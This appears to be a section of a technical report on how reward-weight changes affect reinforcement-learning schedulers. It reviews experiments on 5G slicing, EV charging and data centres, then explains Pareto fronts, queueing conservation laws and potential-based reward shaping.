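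There is no figure for how much retraining alone changes energy or storage, but the two policies retrained with a different idling penalty offer a rough check. Their energy stayed within 6 watt-hours of the original policy's and their storage within one percentage point, which suggests that retraining alone has little effect on either. Changing the other coefficients also moved peak storage in the expected direction in all six cases. The planner therefore probably did respond to 20% changes in its weights, although the size of the response is uncertain with only one seed per setting. Because the energy and storage penalties were changed together, the experiment can't show which of them produced the larger energy reserve.

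*Near-Real-Time Resource Slicing for QoS Optimization in 5G O-RAN* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also tested small changes, running a learned scheduler called xSlice on a working 5G base station with ten smartphones. xSlice divides the radio spectrum between slices, which are groups of connections with similar needs, and PPO keeps training its policy while the network runs. The objective adds up how far each connection falls short of its targets for throughput, delay and error rate, weighted 1, 0.8 and 2 respectively. Yan and colleagues chose these weights with a small grid search so that each shortfall would contribute about equally in typical traffic.

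They then raised and lowered one weight at a time by 0.2, and the performance curves stayed close to the original. That step is a 20% change for throughput, 25% for delay and only 10% for errors, so the three weights were not tested equally. The policy also controls only the share of spectrum that each slice gets. More spectrum tends to improve throughput, delay and errors together, so a slightly different balance between their weights may not require a different split.

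Yan and colleagues conclude that their choice of weights is robust to small changes. That seems reasonable as practical advice for their network, but the paper doesn't report how many repeated runs it used or define how close the curves had to be for the weights to count as robust. It also compares overall performance, a kind of measure that missed most of the response in the Titan planner.

### Doubling the weights of one group

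Yan and colleagues also tried a much larger change on the same network. They doubled all three weights for one slice, left the other two slices alone, and repeated this for each of the three slices. They then measured the share of time that each slice met its service targets, which is calculated without the weights.

With equal weights, all three slices met their targets at similar, high rates. When one slice's weights were doubled, it met its targets almost all the time, and the other two met theirs much less often. The paper again doesn't report how many times each experiment was repeated, but the same pattern appeared whichever slice was favoured, so chance is a less likely explanation. Because the rates were already high, the favoured slice had little room to improve. Much of the visible change was therefore the drop in the other two, which an operator checking only the favoured slice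 would miss.

The two xSlice experiments differed in both the size and the kind of weight change, so they don't establish a threshold between 20% and 100% above which the policy responds. One doubled a slice's whole set of weights, which gives its users priority over those in the other slices competing for the same spectrum. The other changed weights in steps of 0.2, which altered the balance between throughput, delay and errors. Testing whether size or kind made the difference would require raising one slice's whole set by 20%, or doubling the delay weight in every slice.

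The effect of changing the weights probably also depends on the amount of traffic. Both experiments used medium traffic, in which the slices had to compete. When Yan and colleagues compared xSlice with five other schedulers in light traffic, all six delivered similar throughput. Doubling the weights would presumably have had less effect in light traffic, because a shortfall of zero stays zero whatever its weight.

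### A carbon weight from 1 to 10

Doubling a weight doesn't always have such a clear effect. Ou, Razzaque and colleagues (2026) simulated a workplace car park with 25 chargers in *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction*. Every 15 minutes, the policy sets the power at which each connected car charges or discharges back to the grid. They trained it with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that suits continuous values such as charging power.

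The reward consists of three penalties. The scheduler loses 50 points for each kilowatt-hour discharged and 5 for each kilogram of carbon dioxide. It also loses points when drivers' average satisfaction, the fraction of the requested charge that they receive, is below 0.8. This third penalty is 50 times the shortfall, so it can't exceed 40 points in a time step. Discharging a single kilowatt-hour therefore loses more points than leaving every car empty for a time step, even though both weights are 50.

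Ou and colleagues tested carbon weights of 1, 3 and 10 against their usual 5, using 30 simulated days per weight for each mix of wind and solar power. No weight was best in every case. A weight of 10 lowered emissions in some mixes, but typically also reduced satisfaction or made transformer loads less stable. A weight of 1 generally raised emissions when wind, or wind and solar together, supplied a small or medium share of the energy. They chose 5 as the best balance.

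The individual figures are harder to interpret. Ou and colleagues report that, with a quarter of the energy from wind and solar together, a policy trained without the carbon term emitted 48.75 kg of carbon dioxide a day, compared with 49.38 kg at a weight of 1 and 25.47 kg at a weight of 5. With a quarter of the energy from wind alone, the figures were 55.94 kg without the term, 50.22 kg at a weight of 1 and 50.28 kg at a weight of 5.

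The two figures for a weight of 1 could be daily totals or changes from the weight-5 policy, since they accompany a chart of such changes. If they are totals, a weight of 1 had no benefit in the mixed case and worked as well as a weight of 5 in the wind case. If they are changes, the totals would be about 75 and 100 kg, and a small carbon weight would be far worse than none. Under either reading, emissions do not fall steadily as the weight rises.

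Part of the reason may be that the carbon term was tiny compared with the discharge penalty. In the main results for the mixed case, the cars discharged about 374 kilowatt-hours a day. By the printed formula, the discharge penalty is about 18,700 points, compared with 127 for carbon. Even at a weight of 10, carbon would make up less than 2% of the total penalty.

Those 18,700 points are also a reason to doubt the policy. Under the printed formula, leaving every car idle all day would have incurred a satisfaction penalty of at most 3,840 points (40 in each of 96 time steps) and neither of the other two penalties, so it would have scored better than the trained policy. Either training produced a policy far from the best available, or the simulator uses a different formula. The second is possible because the paper also describes the discharge term as a penalty on unused solar energy.

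A fixed rule that charged every car as late as possible gave lower emissions and higher satisfaction than the learned policy in all five energy scenarios of the main results, although it overloaded the transformer much more when there was no local wind or solar power. Because the learned policy was so far from the best available schedule, its uneven response to the changed weights isn't strong evidence about how a well-trained policy would respond.

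More seeds would help settle some of this. Ou and colleagues show five training runs for their chosen reward but don't say how many they ran for the other weights. One run took 10 hours and 46 minutes on a laptop, so five seeds at each of the four weights would have taken about nine days.

### Removing a term altogether

Setting a weight to zero had clearer effects. In the same car park, Ou and colleagues removed one penalty at a time and retrained. Without the carbon term, emissions rose by 91% in the mixed case above and by 11% in the wind case. Without the satisfaction term, average satisfaction fell from 53.75% to 29.11% when solar power supplied half the energy. Without the discharge penalty, discharge rose from 93 to 366 kilowatt-hours a day when wind and solar together supplied half. Each term seems to have affected the quantity it was meant to control.

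However, the unchanged reward also gave inconsistent results. For that last energy mix, with all three penalties in place, daily discharge was 332 kilowatt-hours in the main results but 93 in the removal experiment. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is almost as large as the one Ou and colleagues attribute to removing the penalty. If the two numbers come from different training runs, retraining with the same reward can change discharge nearly as much as removing the penalty does.

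Lee, Prabawa and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Carbon-Aware AI Data Centers*, also removed a carbon term. They simulated three data centres on one regional electricity grid. One agent divides incoming work between the sites. A second agent at each site decides when to run AI training jobs, how many processors to use and how cool to keep the air. All the agents share a reward that adds up the work completed and subtracts weighted penalties for electricity cost, carbon emissions, and dropped training and inference jobs. (Inference jobs are user requests to finished AI models.)

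Lee and colleagues changed more than the reward weight. In the version without carbon, the agents also get no information about the carbon intensity of the electricity at each site, and the grid operator ignores emissions when it decides which generators to run. The results therefore show the combined effect of these changes. They are still informative because Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with four learning methods. The table shows what changed when they added carbon awareness. The last two columns are calculated from the reported emissions and megawatt-hours per tonne of carbon dioxide.

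| Learning method | Total emissions | Electricity used | Emissions per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent PPO, simple networks | −2% | +1% | −3% |
| Transformer, agents act simultaneously | −1% | +3% | −4% |
| Multi-agent transformer, separate decoders | −9% | −6% | −3% |
| Multi-agent transformer, agents act in turn | −19% | −18% | −1% |

The same change to the reward and inputs reduced emissions by 1% with one method and by 19% with another, so the effect of a reward term can depend heavily on how the policy learns. The ranking of the methods also depends on the metric. The method Lee and colleagues propose cut total emissions the most, mainly by using less electricity, but cut emissions per megawatt-hour the least.

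Charts of the proposed method show most of the work going to the site with the cleanest power, but there are no matching charts for the version without carbon. The training curves average three seeds, but the outcome table doesn't give the spread between them, so the differences of a few per cent could easily be chance.

Much of the 19% seems to come from cooling. Without the carbon package, the proposed method's sites used 39% more electricity than their computers needed, and with it they used 8% more. The electricity bill also fell by 18%, which is surprising at first because the version without carbon penalized electricity use only through its cost.

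The scale of the weights may explain this result. Lee and colleagues set the carbon weight to 50 times the cost weight. With a cost weight of 1, a kilowatt-hour that costs 10 cents and causes 0.6 kg of emissions has a cost penalty of 0.1 and a carbon penalty of 0.6 × 50 = 30. Unless the simulator rescales the terms first, removing the carbon term removes more than 99% of the penalty on using electricity, including electricity for cooling.

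The change in dropped jobs also looks very different depending on the metric. With the carbon package, the proposed method dropped 419 jobs a day instead of 45. That is a ninefold increase, but because about 182,000 jobs arrive each day, the share of jobs dropped rose from 0.02% to 0.23%.

Lee and colleagues also varied the ratio of the cost weight to the carbon weight without removing either. As the ratio rose, cost fell and emissions increased, as a designer would expect. They don't state how many seeds they used in this experiment. A ratio also doesn't fully specify a reward with five terms, so anyone reusing this result needs to know which of the two weights changed. Doubling the cost weight and halving the carbon weight both double the ratio, but the first raises the penalty for using electricity relative to the reward for completed work, and the second lowers it. Removing the carbon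 term makes the ratio infinite, and cost rose when they did that.

### A flat curve from an optimiser

Another chart by Lee and colleagues shows the effect of a penalty parameter in an ordinary optimisation problem, with no reinforcement learning. The grid operator minimises power losses plus the parameter times emissions. The parameter has little effect below 0.1. Above 0.1, emissions fall and power losses on the grid increase. Because nothing is learned here, the small effect below 0.1 isn't evidence about how a trained scheduler responds to its weights, but it does show that a weight can have almost no effect for reasons other than a training failure.

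In their other experiments, Lee and colleagues set this parameter to 0.01, well within the range where results stayed flat. The operator's own carbon penalty therefore probably contributed little to the savings in the table above, so most of them must have come from the agents' reward and the carbon information they received.

### The experiments by size of change

None of these studies tested both small and large changes to one weight with several seeds at every setting. The table below runs from the smallest change to the largest. It includes the switch from slowdown to completion time in DeepRM, the cluster scheduler from the first section. Lee and colleagues' ratio sweep is listed next to the other carbon sweep because the ratio alone does not show how much each weight changed.

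| Change | Scheduler and study | Training seeds per setting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight by 10% to 25% | 5G network, Yan and colleagues | Not stated | Overall performance almost unchanged |
| One coefficient, or a pair, by 20% | Titan probe, Li and colleagues | 1 | Reward −2.6% to +0.9%; spare energy between 10 and 104 Wh, originally 46 |
| All of one slice's weights doubled | 5G network, Yan and colleagues | Not stated | Favoured slice almost always met its targets; the others did so much less often |
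| Carbon weight of 1, 3 or 10 in place of 5 | Vehicle charging, Ou and colleagues | Not stated | Uneven; no steady fall in emissions |
| Ratio of cost weight to carbon weight | Data centres, Lee and colleagues | Not stated | Lower cost and higher emissions as the ratio rose |
| Relative job weights by up to 15 times | Computing cluster, DeepRM | Not stated | Each policy did best on its own metric |
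| One penalty removed | Vehicle charging, Ou and colleagues | Not stated | Large changes in the intended quantity, but inconsistent baselines |
| Carbon penalty and carbon information removed | Data centres, Lee and colleagues | 3 for the training curves, not stated for the outcomes | Adding them back cut emissions by 1% to 19%, depending on the learning method |

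## When changing the weights leaves the best schedule unchanged

Even an algorithm that always finds the best schedule could return the same one after a designer changes the reward weights. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two different reward functions can have exactly the same optimal policy. So if retraining across a range of weights doesn't change the schedule, the designer has to find out whether the best schedule should have changed. Several features of a scheduling problem can keep it the same, and the designer can detect most of them by calculation, without any training.

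### One schedule can stay best over a wide range of weights

Suppose a scheduler can choose from three policies that differ in average waiting time and daily energy use. It minimises w × wait + (1 − w) × energy, which is a weighted-sum reward with the sign reversed.

| Policy | Wait (min) | Energy (kWh) | Cost at w = 0.4 | Cost at w = 0.8 | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 64.0 | 28.0 | above 0.833 |
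| B | 14 | 80 | 53.6 | 27.2 | between 0.385 and 0.833 |
| C | 30 | 70 | 54.0 | 38.0 | below 0.385 |

Doubling w from 0.4 to 0.8 does not change the best schedule, because B has the lowest cost at both settings. The doubling also lowers the weight on energy from 0.6 to 0.2, so the ratio of w to the energy weight rises sixfold, from 0.67 to 4.

That ratio, w/(1 − w), is the number of kilowatt-hours that count the same as one minute of waiting in the reward. Moving from A to B saves 20 kWh and adds 4 minutes, a saving of 5 kWh per extra minute. Moving from B to C saves 10 kWh and adds 16 minutes, a saving of 0.625 kWh per extra minute. B is therefore best whenever the ratio is between 0.625 and 5, an eightfold range.

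The effect of changing a weight also depends on its starting value. Cutting w by 5%, from 0.4 to 0.38, makes C the best policy and more than doubles the wait, from 14 minutes to 30. A sweep from 0.4 upwards would miss this change.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) explain the general pattern in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. A policy's wait and energy use don't depend on w, so its weighted total is a straight line when plotted against w. For B, the line is 80 − 66w. The best achievable cost at each w is the height of the lowest line there, so its graph is concave and made of straight pieces that meet at corners. The best policy stays the same along each piece and changes only at a corner. For rewards, where higher is better, the graph follows the highest line instead and is convex.

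The argument works only if the set of candidate policies is finite. This holds for many scheduling problems, because a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Roijers and colleagues show that when the objective is a weighted sum, one of these policies is always among the best. Choosing at random between A and B gives average outcomes on the line between theirs, but no such mixture can achieve a better weighted sum than the better of the two.

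With continuous actions, there may be no range of weights over which the best schedule stays the same. Suppose the scheduler sets a machine's speed, and an average wait of t minutes takes 1,000/t kWh. The lowest cost is then at t = √(1,000(1 − w)/w), which is 38.7 minutes at w = 0.4 and 15.8 minutes at w = 0.8. Even a 1% change in w changes the best speed slightly. But if the machine can't bring the wait below 20 minutes, its top speed is best for every w above 0.714, so changing w within that range doesn't change the best speed.

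Large problems also tend to respond more smoothly than the three-policy example. Each day's jobs may have their own switching weights, so raising w changes the best schedule on some days and not on others, and the average over many days moves in small steps. Long flat ranges are more likely when the scheduler can behave in only a few distinct ways, like an autoscaler with a handful of processor targets.

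### Efficient schedules that no weights can make best

A fourth policy, D, has a wait of 22 minutes and uses 76 kWh of energy. None of the other three matches or beats D on both measures, so D belongs to the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without making another worse. An operator might well prefer D as a compromise between B and C.

No value of w makes D the best policy. The average of B and C is 22 minutes and 75 kWh, and D has the same time but uses 1 kWh more. At any w, the cost of this average point is the average of the costs of B and C, so at least one of them costs less than D. D comes closest at w = 0.385, where B and C both cost 54.6 and D costs 55.2.

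In a sweep, the wait therefore stays at 30 minutes, jumps to 14 when w passes 0.385, and never takes the 22 minutes that D would give. Weighted sums can recover the full Pareto front when it is convex, as Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. Here the front is non-convex because D lies on the worse side of the line between its neighbours.

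Nguyen (2018) gives a sharper example in *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*. A submarine searches for treasure on a small grid and loses a point for every move. It can collect 1 point of treasure in 3 moves, 26.25 in 5 or 100 in 7. Weights of 0.01 on treasure and 0.99 on time led the trained policy to the nearest treasure. With equal weights, the farthest one is best. No positive weights make the middle one best, because it beats the nearest only if the time weight is less than 12.6 times the treasure weight, and beats the farthest only if the time weight is more than 36.9 times the treasure weight.

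If the two weights add up to 1, the farthest treasure has the best total whenever the treasure weight is above about 0.04. Someone who tested treasure weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would see the same behaviour five times and could easily conclude that training had failed.

The missing compromise matters less if the operator can alternate between policies. Running B on half the days and C on the other half averages a 22-minute wait and 75 kWh, which beats D. Roijers and colleagues make the same point with three actions that give reward pairs of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. No weights make the third action best, and when the discount factor γ is above 0.5, alternating between the other two beats it on both objectives.

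But an average can leave out differences that people care about. With the mixture of B and C, users wait 14 minutes one day and 30 the next, while with D they might wait 22 every day. Roijers and colleagues point out that choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate even if the average outcome is good. An operator who wants D itself needs something other than a weighted sum.

### Finding the weights at which the best schedule changes

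The most direct test is to shrink the problem until a computer can solve it exactly. Eight jobs on one machine have 40,320 possible orders, and a program can calculate the waiting time, energy use and missed deadlines for all of them in seconds. The designer then applies each set of weights to that list to find the best order. Because the list contains every possible schedule, this shows how the best choice depends on the weights, which rescoring the results of one trained policy does not.

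When there are too many schedules to list, an exact solver can take the place of the list. Roijers and colleagues warn that solving a problem repeatedly at chosen weights doesn't obviously cover every case, because there are infinitely many weights. With two objectives, a simple procedure avoids guessing:

1. Solve with nearly all the weight on waiting, then with nearly all of it on energy. In the example this gives A and C.
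2. Calculate the weight at which those two policies tie. A and C both cost 46 at w = 0.6.
3. Solve again at that weight. B costs only 40.4, so it is a new best policy.
4. Repeat for each neighbouring pair. A and B tie at 0.833, B and C tie at 0.385, and solving there finds nothing better.

After five solves, the designer knows every switching weight. The procedure never finds D because D is not the best schedule at any weight, but a full list of schedules would show that D is efficient.

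If the exact best schedule changes between two weights and the trained policy doesn't, the problem lies in training. If neither changes, the policy may be maximizing the reward correctly. Small instances tend to have wider ranges of weights that leave the best schedule unchanged, because they have fewer possible schedules. It helps to repeat the test with, for example, four, six and eight jobs to see whether these ranges narrow. The small instances also need the same kind of congestion as the real system, or they may leave out the conflict that the weights are supposed to settle.

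### Totals that no ordering can change

Some reward terms, like makespan in the two-job example, have the same value in every order. In another example, three jobs that need 1, 2 and 3 minutes are all waiting at time zero for one machine that never idles. They can run in six orders.

| Order of job lengths | Mean completion time | Mean slowdown | Makespan | Sum of length × completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
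| 1, 2, 3 | 3.33 | 1.50 | 6 | 25 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3.67 | 1.78 | 6 | 25 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3.67 | 2.00 | 6 | 25 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4.33 | 2.67 | 6 | 25 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 4.33 | 2.89 | 6 | 25 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4.67 | 3.17 | 6 | 25 |

The constant 25 in the last column is less obvious than the constant makespan. A designer could multiply each job's delay by its length to give large jobs more importance, without realizing that on this machine the term doesn't affect the best order, whether its weight is 0.1 or 1,000.

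Dijkstra (1982) gives a short proof in *On Kleinrock's Theorem*. Suppose job p, of length Rp, runs immediately before job q, of length Rq. Swapping them makes p wait longer by Rq and q wait less by Rp. When each wait is multiplied by the job's own length, p's product rises by Rp × Rq and q's falls by the same amount, so the sum doesn't change. Adjacent swaps can turn any order into any other, so every order gives the same sum. The same holds for completion times, because a completion time is the wait plus the job's length, which is fixed.

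The result also holds for a queue in which jobs keep arriving. Kleinrock (1965) proved it in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines* for jobs that arrive at random at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). Virtamo writes the law, in the lecture notes *Priority queues*, as

ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + … + ρₖWₖ = ρR / (1 − ρ)

Here each class of jobs has an average wait W and a load ρ, the fraction of the server's time that the class uses. On the right, ρ without a subscript is the total load, and R is the average time left on the job in service when a new job arrives, counted as zero if the server is idle.

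This is because the amount of unfinished work in the system doesn't depend on the order in which jobs run. It rises by a job's length when the job arrives and falls by one minute per minute while the server is busy. By Little's law, the sum on the left is the average work waiting in the queue, so it can't change either. A scheduler can shorten one class's wait only by lengthening another's. If all the classes have the same average job length, the scheduler also can't change the average number of jobs waiting, or therefore the overall average wait.

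Dijkstra lists the law's conditions from an earlier formulation by C. A. R. Hoare. The server must never idle while a job waits, the order must not affect when jobs arrive or how long they take, and jobs must run without interruption. Learned schedulers often break at least one of these. Some can hold back a job in case a more urgent one arrives, and when a server processes requests in batches, the total time depends on which requests it groups together. Ayesta (2007), in *A Unifying Conservation Law for Single-Server Queues*, derives a more general law for a single server that never idles while work waits. It also covers schedulers that interrupt jobs or use job lengths known in advance.

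Kleinrock's version does not hold with two servers. In Dijkstra's counterexample, three jobs of length 1, 1 and 2 arrive together at two servers. If the two short jobs start first, the long one waits 1 minute, and the sum of length × wait is 2. If the long job and one short job start first, the other short job waits 1 minute, and the sum is 1. The makespan also drops from 3 minutes to 2, but the completion times add up to 5 in both cases. The order here therefore affects makespan but not mean completion time, the reverse of the one-machine example.

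The hand-written rules that help to interpret a retraining sweep can also reveal a fixed term. If the term's total barely varies from rule to rule, its weight probably can't affect the order of jobs. If the learned scheduler can idle or interrupt jobs, the comparison should also include a rule that does so, because idling or interrupting may be the only way to change the total.

### Objectives that agree about the best schedule

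In the table of three jobs, mean completion time and mean slowdown both vary a great deal, but both are lowest for the order 1, 2, 3. Any reward that combines them with positive weights therefore has the same best order. If a designer multiplied one weight by 1,000 and retrained, the scheduler should still choose that order.

This agreement extends beyond those three jobs. Suppose jobs of length p and q are next to each other on one machine, and the reward multiplies their completion times by a and b. Running p first delays q by p minutes, which adds bp to the penalty. Running q first delays p by q minutes, which adds aq. Job p should therefore go first if a/p is larger than b/q. The shorter job goes first both with equal weights, as in mean completion time, and with weights of 1/length, as in slowdown. If the weights equal the lengths, the two ratios are always equal and the order doesn't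 matter, which gives the constant sum of 25. Only weights that grow faster than the lengths would favour the longer job.

Switching DeepRM between these two rewards did change its policy, but its cluster ran several jobs at once, so the simple rule doesn't apply there. On a single machine with all the jobs waiting at the start, the same switch would not have changed the best order.

Nguyen remarks that designers can combine objectives into one if they are "independent or directly related". In both cases, changing the weights leaves the best schedule unchanged, because weights matter only when improving one objective makes another worse. As an example of independent objectives, suppose the order of jobs affects only waiting time and the temperature of the server room affects only energy use. The same order and temperature are then best for any positive weights.

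The usual check, calculating the correlation between two metrics over many schedules, can be misleading because poor schedules often do badly on every metric. For example, a schedule that leaves machines idle for no reason has long waits and wastes electricity, so waiting time and energy use will rise together in a sample with many such schedules. The two metrics may conflict only among good schedules, as they do among A, B and C.

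A better test is to optimise each term separately, either exactly on small instances or by training one policy per term, and compare the results on every metric. If the policy with the lowest wait also has the lowest energy use, it is best however the two terms are weighted. In the earlier example, A has the lowest wait and C has the lowest energy use. They differ by 20 minutes and 30 kWh, so the objectives conflict. A scheduler that stays on B over a wide range of weights is therefore at a corner of the Pareto front.

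### Light load

A scheduler has little to decide when jobs rarely have to queue. Virtamo's formulas for a server with two priority classes show how quickly the effect of priority grows with load. If the server always finishes the job it has started, the average waits are

W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁)  and  W₂ = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂))

where class 1 has priority. The table applies them to two classes that each make up half the load, with job lengths that follow an exponential distribution and average one minute. The last column shows how often a finishing job leaves at least two others waiting, which is when the order can matter.

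| Total load | Wait with priority | Wait without priority | Difference | Finishing jobs that leave two or more waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 s | 7.0 s | 0.7 s | 1% |
| 50% | 40 s | 80 s | 40 s | 25% |
| 90% | 98 s | 982 s | 884 s | 81% |

At 10% load, even absolute priority saves less than a second, so no weight on one class's waiting time could have a visible effect. At 90% load, absolute priority saves almost 15 minutes. The average wait over both classes is about 6.7, 60 and 540 seconds in the three rows, whichever class has priority, as the conservation law requires.

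The 5G experiments in the previous section fit this pattern, since six different schedulers had similar throughput in light traffic. But an energy weight could matter more at 10% load than at 90%, because a scheduler with little work to do may have more freedom to switch off machines or wait for cleaner electricity.

To test for this cause, the designer can repeat the comparison of hand-written rules at several loads and plot the gap between the best and worst rules. If the gap is a fraction of a second at the load used for the sweep but several minutes at a higher load, the sweep tested the weights where the choice of schedule made little difference. Daily averages can also hide the effect of the weights. If a cluster is busy for only one hour in 24, a large change in that hour will barely move the daily mean, so reporting busy periods separately would help.

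### Masks and fixed rules

Many schedulers combine the learned policy with rules it can't override, such as the Titan planner's action mask or RLScheduler's optional backfilling. These rules can be good engineering, but each one removes choices that the weights might otherwise have affected.

Suppose the operator in the first example adds a rule that no job may wait more than 20 minutes, and suppose A and B can obey it. C and D can't, because their average waits are already longer than that. B is now the best policy for every w below 0.833, including 0, so lowering the weight on waiting within that range no longer changes the best policy to C, and energy use never falls below 80 kWh.

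A mask can also make a penalty redundant. If the reward subtracts 100 points for overloading a machine, but a mask already prevents overloads, the scheduler never incurs the penalty, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 makes no difference. The energy penalty in the Titan planner, however, applied well before the mask's safety limit, so changing it could still affect the policy.

Logging the number of permitted actions at each decision shows how much choice the policy has. If 95% of decisions have only one permitted action, the weights can affect only the other 5%. Those few decisions may still be important, so the designer should also rerun the same traces with a policy that picks randomly among the permitted actions, and then with a deliberately bad policy. If all three policies produce nearly the same waits and energy use, the fixed rules determine the result. Repeating the sweep in simulation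 without the mask shows which rule is responsible.

### When doing nothing scores best

Very different weights can also lead to the same useless best policy. Nguyen tested a standard control problem in which a car must escape from a valley. The engine is too weak to climb the right-hand slope directly, so the car must first reverse up the left-hand one to gain momentum. The reward has separate penalties for each time step, each backward acceleration and each forward acceleration. An episode ends when the car escapes or after 100 steps.

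Nguyen trained a deep Q-network with six sets of weights. Three of them put no weight on time: one penalised only backward acceleration, one penalised only forward acceleration, and one gave half the weight to each. In all three cases the network learned never to use the engine. This was the best policy for those weights, because without a time penalty a car that stays at the bottom of the valley scores 0, the highest score possible when the reward consists only of penalties.

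Nguyen concludes that this can happen when the weight on time is too low, but the experiment supports a narrower claim, because the time weight in those three cases was exactly zero. A small positive weight might still have the same result. Suppose escaping took 60 steps with the engine on throughout, with a weight of u on time and v on acceleration in either direction. The total penalty would be 60u + 60v for escaping and 100u for doing nothing, so escaping would be better only if u were more than 1.5 times v. As long as the ratio of u to v stayed below 1.5, changing the weights would leave doing nothing as the best choice.

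A scheduler can have the same problem if it is allowed to reject jobs. Suppose there is a fourth policy besides A, B and C that runs nothing and uses no energy, and the simulator stops counting each job's wait after 120 minutes. The fourth policy's cost is then 120w, which is the lowest of the four whenever w is below 0.43. Every weight in that range therefore gives an empty schedule, and C is no longer best at any weight. The car-park reward in the previous section may have had a similar flaw, because under the printed formula a policy that left every car idle would have scored higher than the trained one.

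This is the easiest cause to rule out. Before training, the designer can calculate the reward for doing nothing, and for repeating each available action, at every weight in the planned sweep. If one of these trivial policies scores better than a reasonable hand-written schedule, the designer should change the reward before running the sweep.

### Reward changes that never affect the best policy

The causes described so far depend on the jobs and machines, but some changes to a reward leave the best policy the same in any environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified two kinds in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

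Positive rescaling leaves the best schedule unchanged. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's expected return by that number, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Raising all the weights from (1, 0.5, 2) to (10, 5, 20) therefore doesn't test weight sensitivity, because only the ratios between the weights can affect which policy is best.

The other is potential-based shaping, which designers use to give the learner more frequent guidance. They choose a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. Whenever the system moves from state s to state s′, they add

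F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T after T steps, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy. The expected return of each action in a state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues, adds that this holds for any policy and not only the best one, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies too.

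The proof requires that the potential depend only on the state and that the γ in the formula be the one used in training. If γ is 1, according to the slides, every policy must also eventually reach a final state, and that state must have a potential of zero. In a continuing problem with γ below 1, the last term shrinks towards zero as long as the potential stays within fixed limits.

A bonus for every finished job is an example from scheduling. With three jobs waiting at the start and γ = 1, setting Φ to −5 times the number of unfinished jobs gives a bonus of 5 each time a job finishes. Every order of the jobs earns the same total bonus of 15, so raising the bonus per job from 5 to 50 doesn't change which order is best.

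The bonus does matter if the conditions fail. If the episode ends after 4 minutes, running jobs of 1, 2 and 3 minutes shortest-first earns two bonuses, while longest-first earns one. If the episode runs to the end but γ is 0.9 per minute, shortest-first earns 2.16 bonuses after discounting and longest-first earns 1.85. A potential-based version with γ = 0.9 would add a small reward for each unfinished job in every minute, which exactly cancels the advantage of finishing early.

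A fixed penalty per time step doesn't change which schedule is best if every episode has the same length. If the episode ends when the last job finishes, the penalty penalises makespan, and its weight may change the best schedule.

Klassen's slides also show a bonus that isn't potential-based. A learner loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal, and the designer adds 3 points for every step towards it. Moving one step forward and one step back then earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so without discounting, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, which rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. A scheduler that gets a bonus for each job it starts, and can pause and restart jobs, could collect points in the same way. With a potential-based bonus, it would lose those points at every pause.

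Ng and colleagues also show that potential-based terms are the only added rewards guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. With any other kind, the designer can't rule out a change without knowing more about the problem, but the best policy may still stay the same in a given scheduler, as policy B's eightfold range shows.

Replacing a random reward with its expected value also leaves the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) includes this under S′-redistribution, which lets the designer change how the reward depends on the next state, s′, as long as its expected value for each state and action stays the same. If a patient has a 20% chance of missing an appointment, a penalty of 10 for each missed appointment has the same expected value as a fixed penalty of 2 for each booking. The outpatient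 scheduler in the first section uses estimated rewards of this kind, but the equivalence holds only if its predictions are right on average for each state and action.

To check whether a reward term falls into one of these groups, the designer can run several very different policies on the same traces, from the same starting state to the end of each episode. The designer then adds up the term for each policy, using the same discounting as in training. A potential-based term has the same total for every policy, apart from any potential left at the end. A term whose total is the same across policies on a few traces might still vary on others, so the term's formula is better evidence when it is available.

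Changing a reward weight can affect the policy that training produces even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, for several algorithms that learn a value for each action, adding a potential-based reward leads to the same updates as starting from different values. Learning can be faster or slower depending on how good those starting values are. If training stops before the policy has settled, the trained policy may therefore vary across a sweep of the shaping term's weight, even though the best policy does not.

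## When the best schedule changes but training does not find it

An exact solver can reveal a training failure on small instances, but the full-size problem is usually too large for one. The designer can still look for missed schedules by rescoring every policy from the sweep, and every hand-written rule, at every weight setting. If another policy or rule scores higher than a policy at the weights that policy was trained on, training missed a better schedule.

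In the previous section's example, policy A has a wait of 10 minutes and uses 100 kWh, and policy B has a wait of 14 minutes and uses 80 kWh. Suppose training at w = 0.9 produces B, whose weighted sum of wait and energy is 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 80 = 20.6. A's sum at that weight is 19, and lower is better, so if any other run reached A, the run at 0.9 missed a better schedule. If no other run found a better policy, the run at 0.9 may still have missed one, because all the runs may have missed the same schedule.

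### How hard each term pulls

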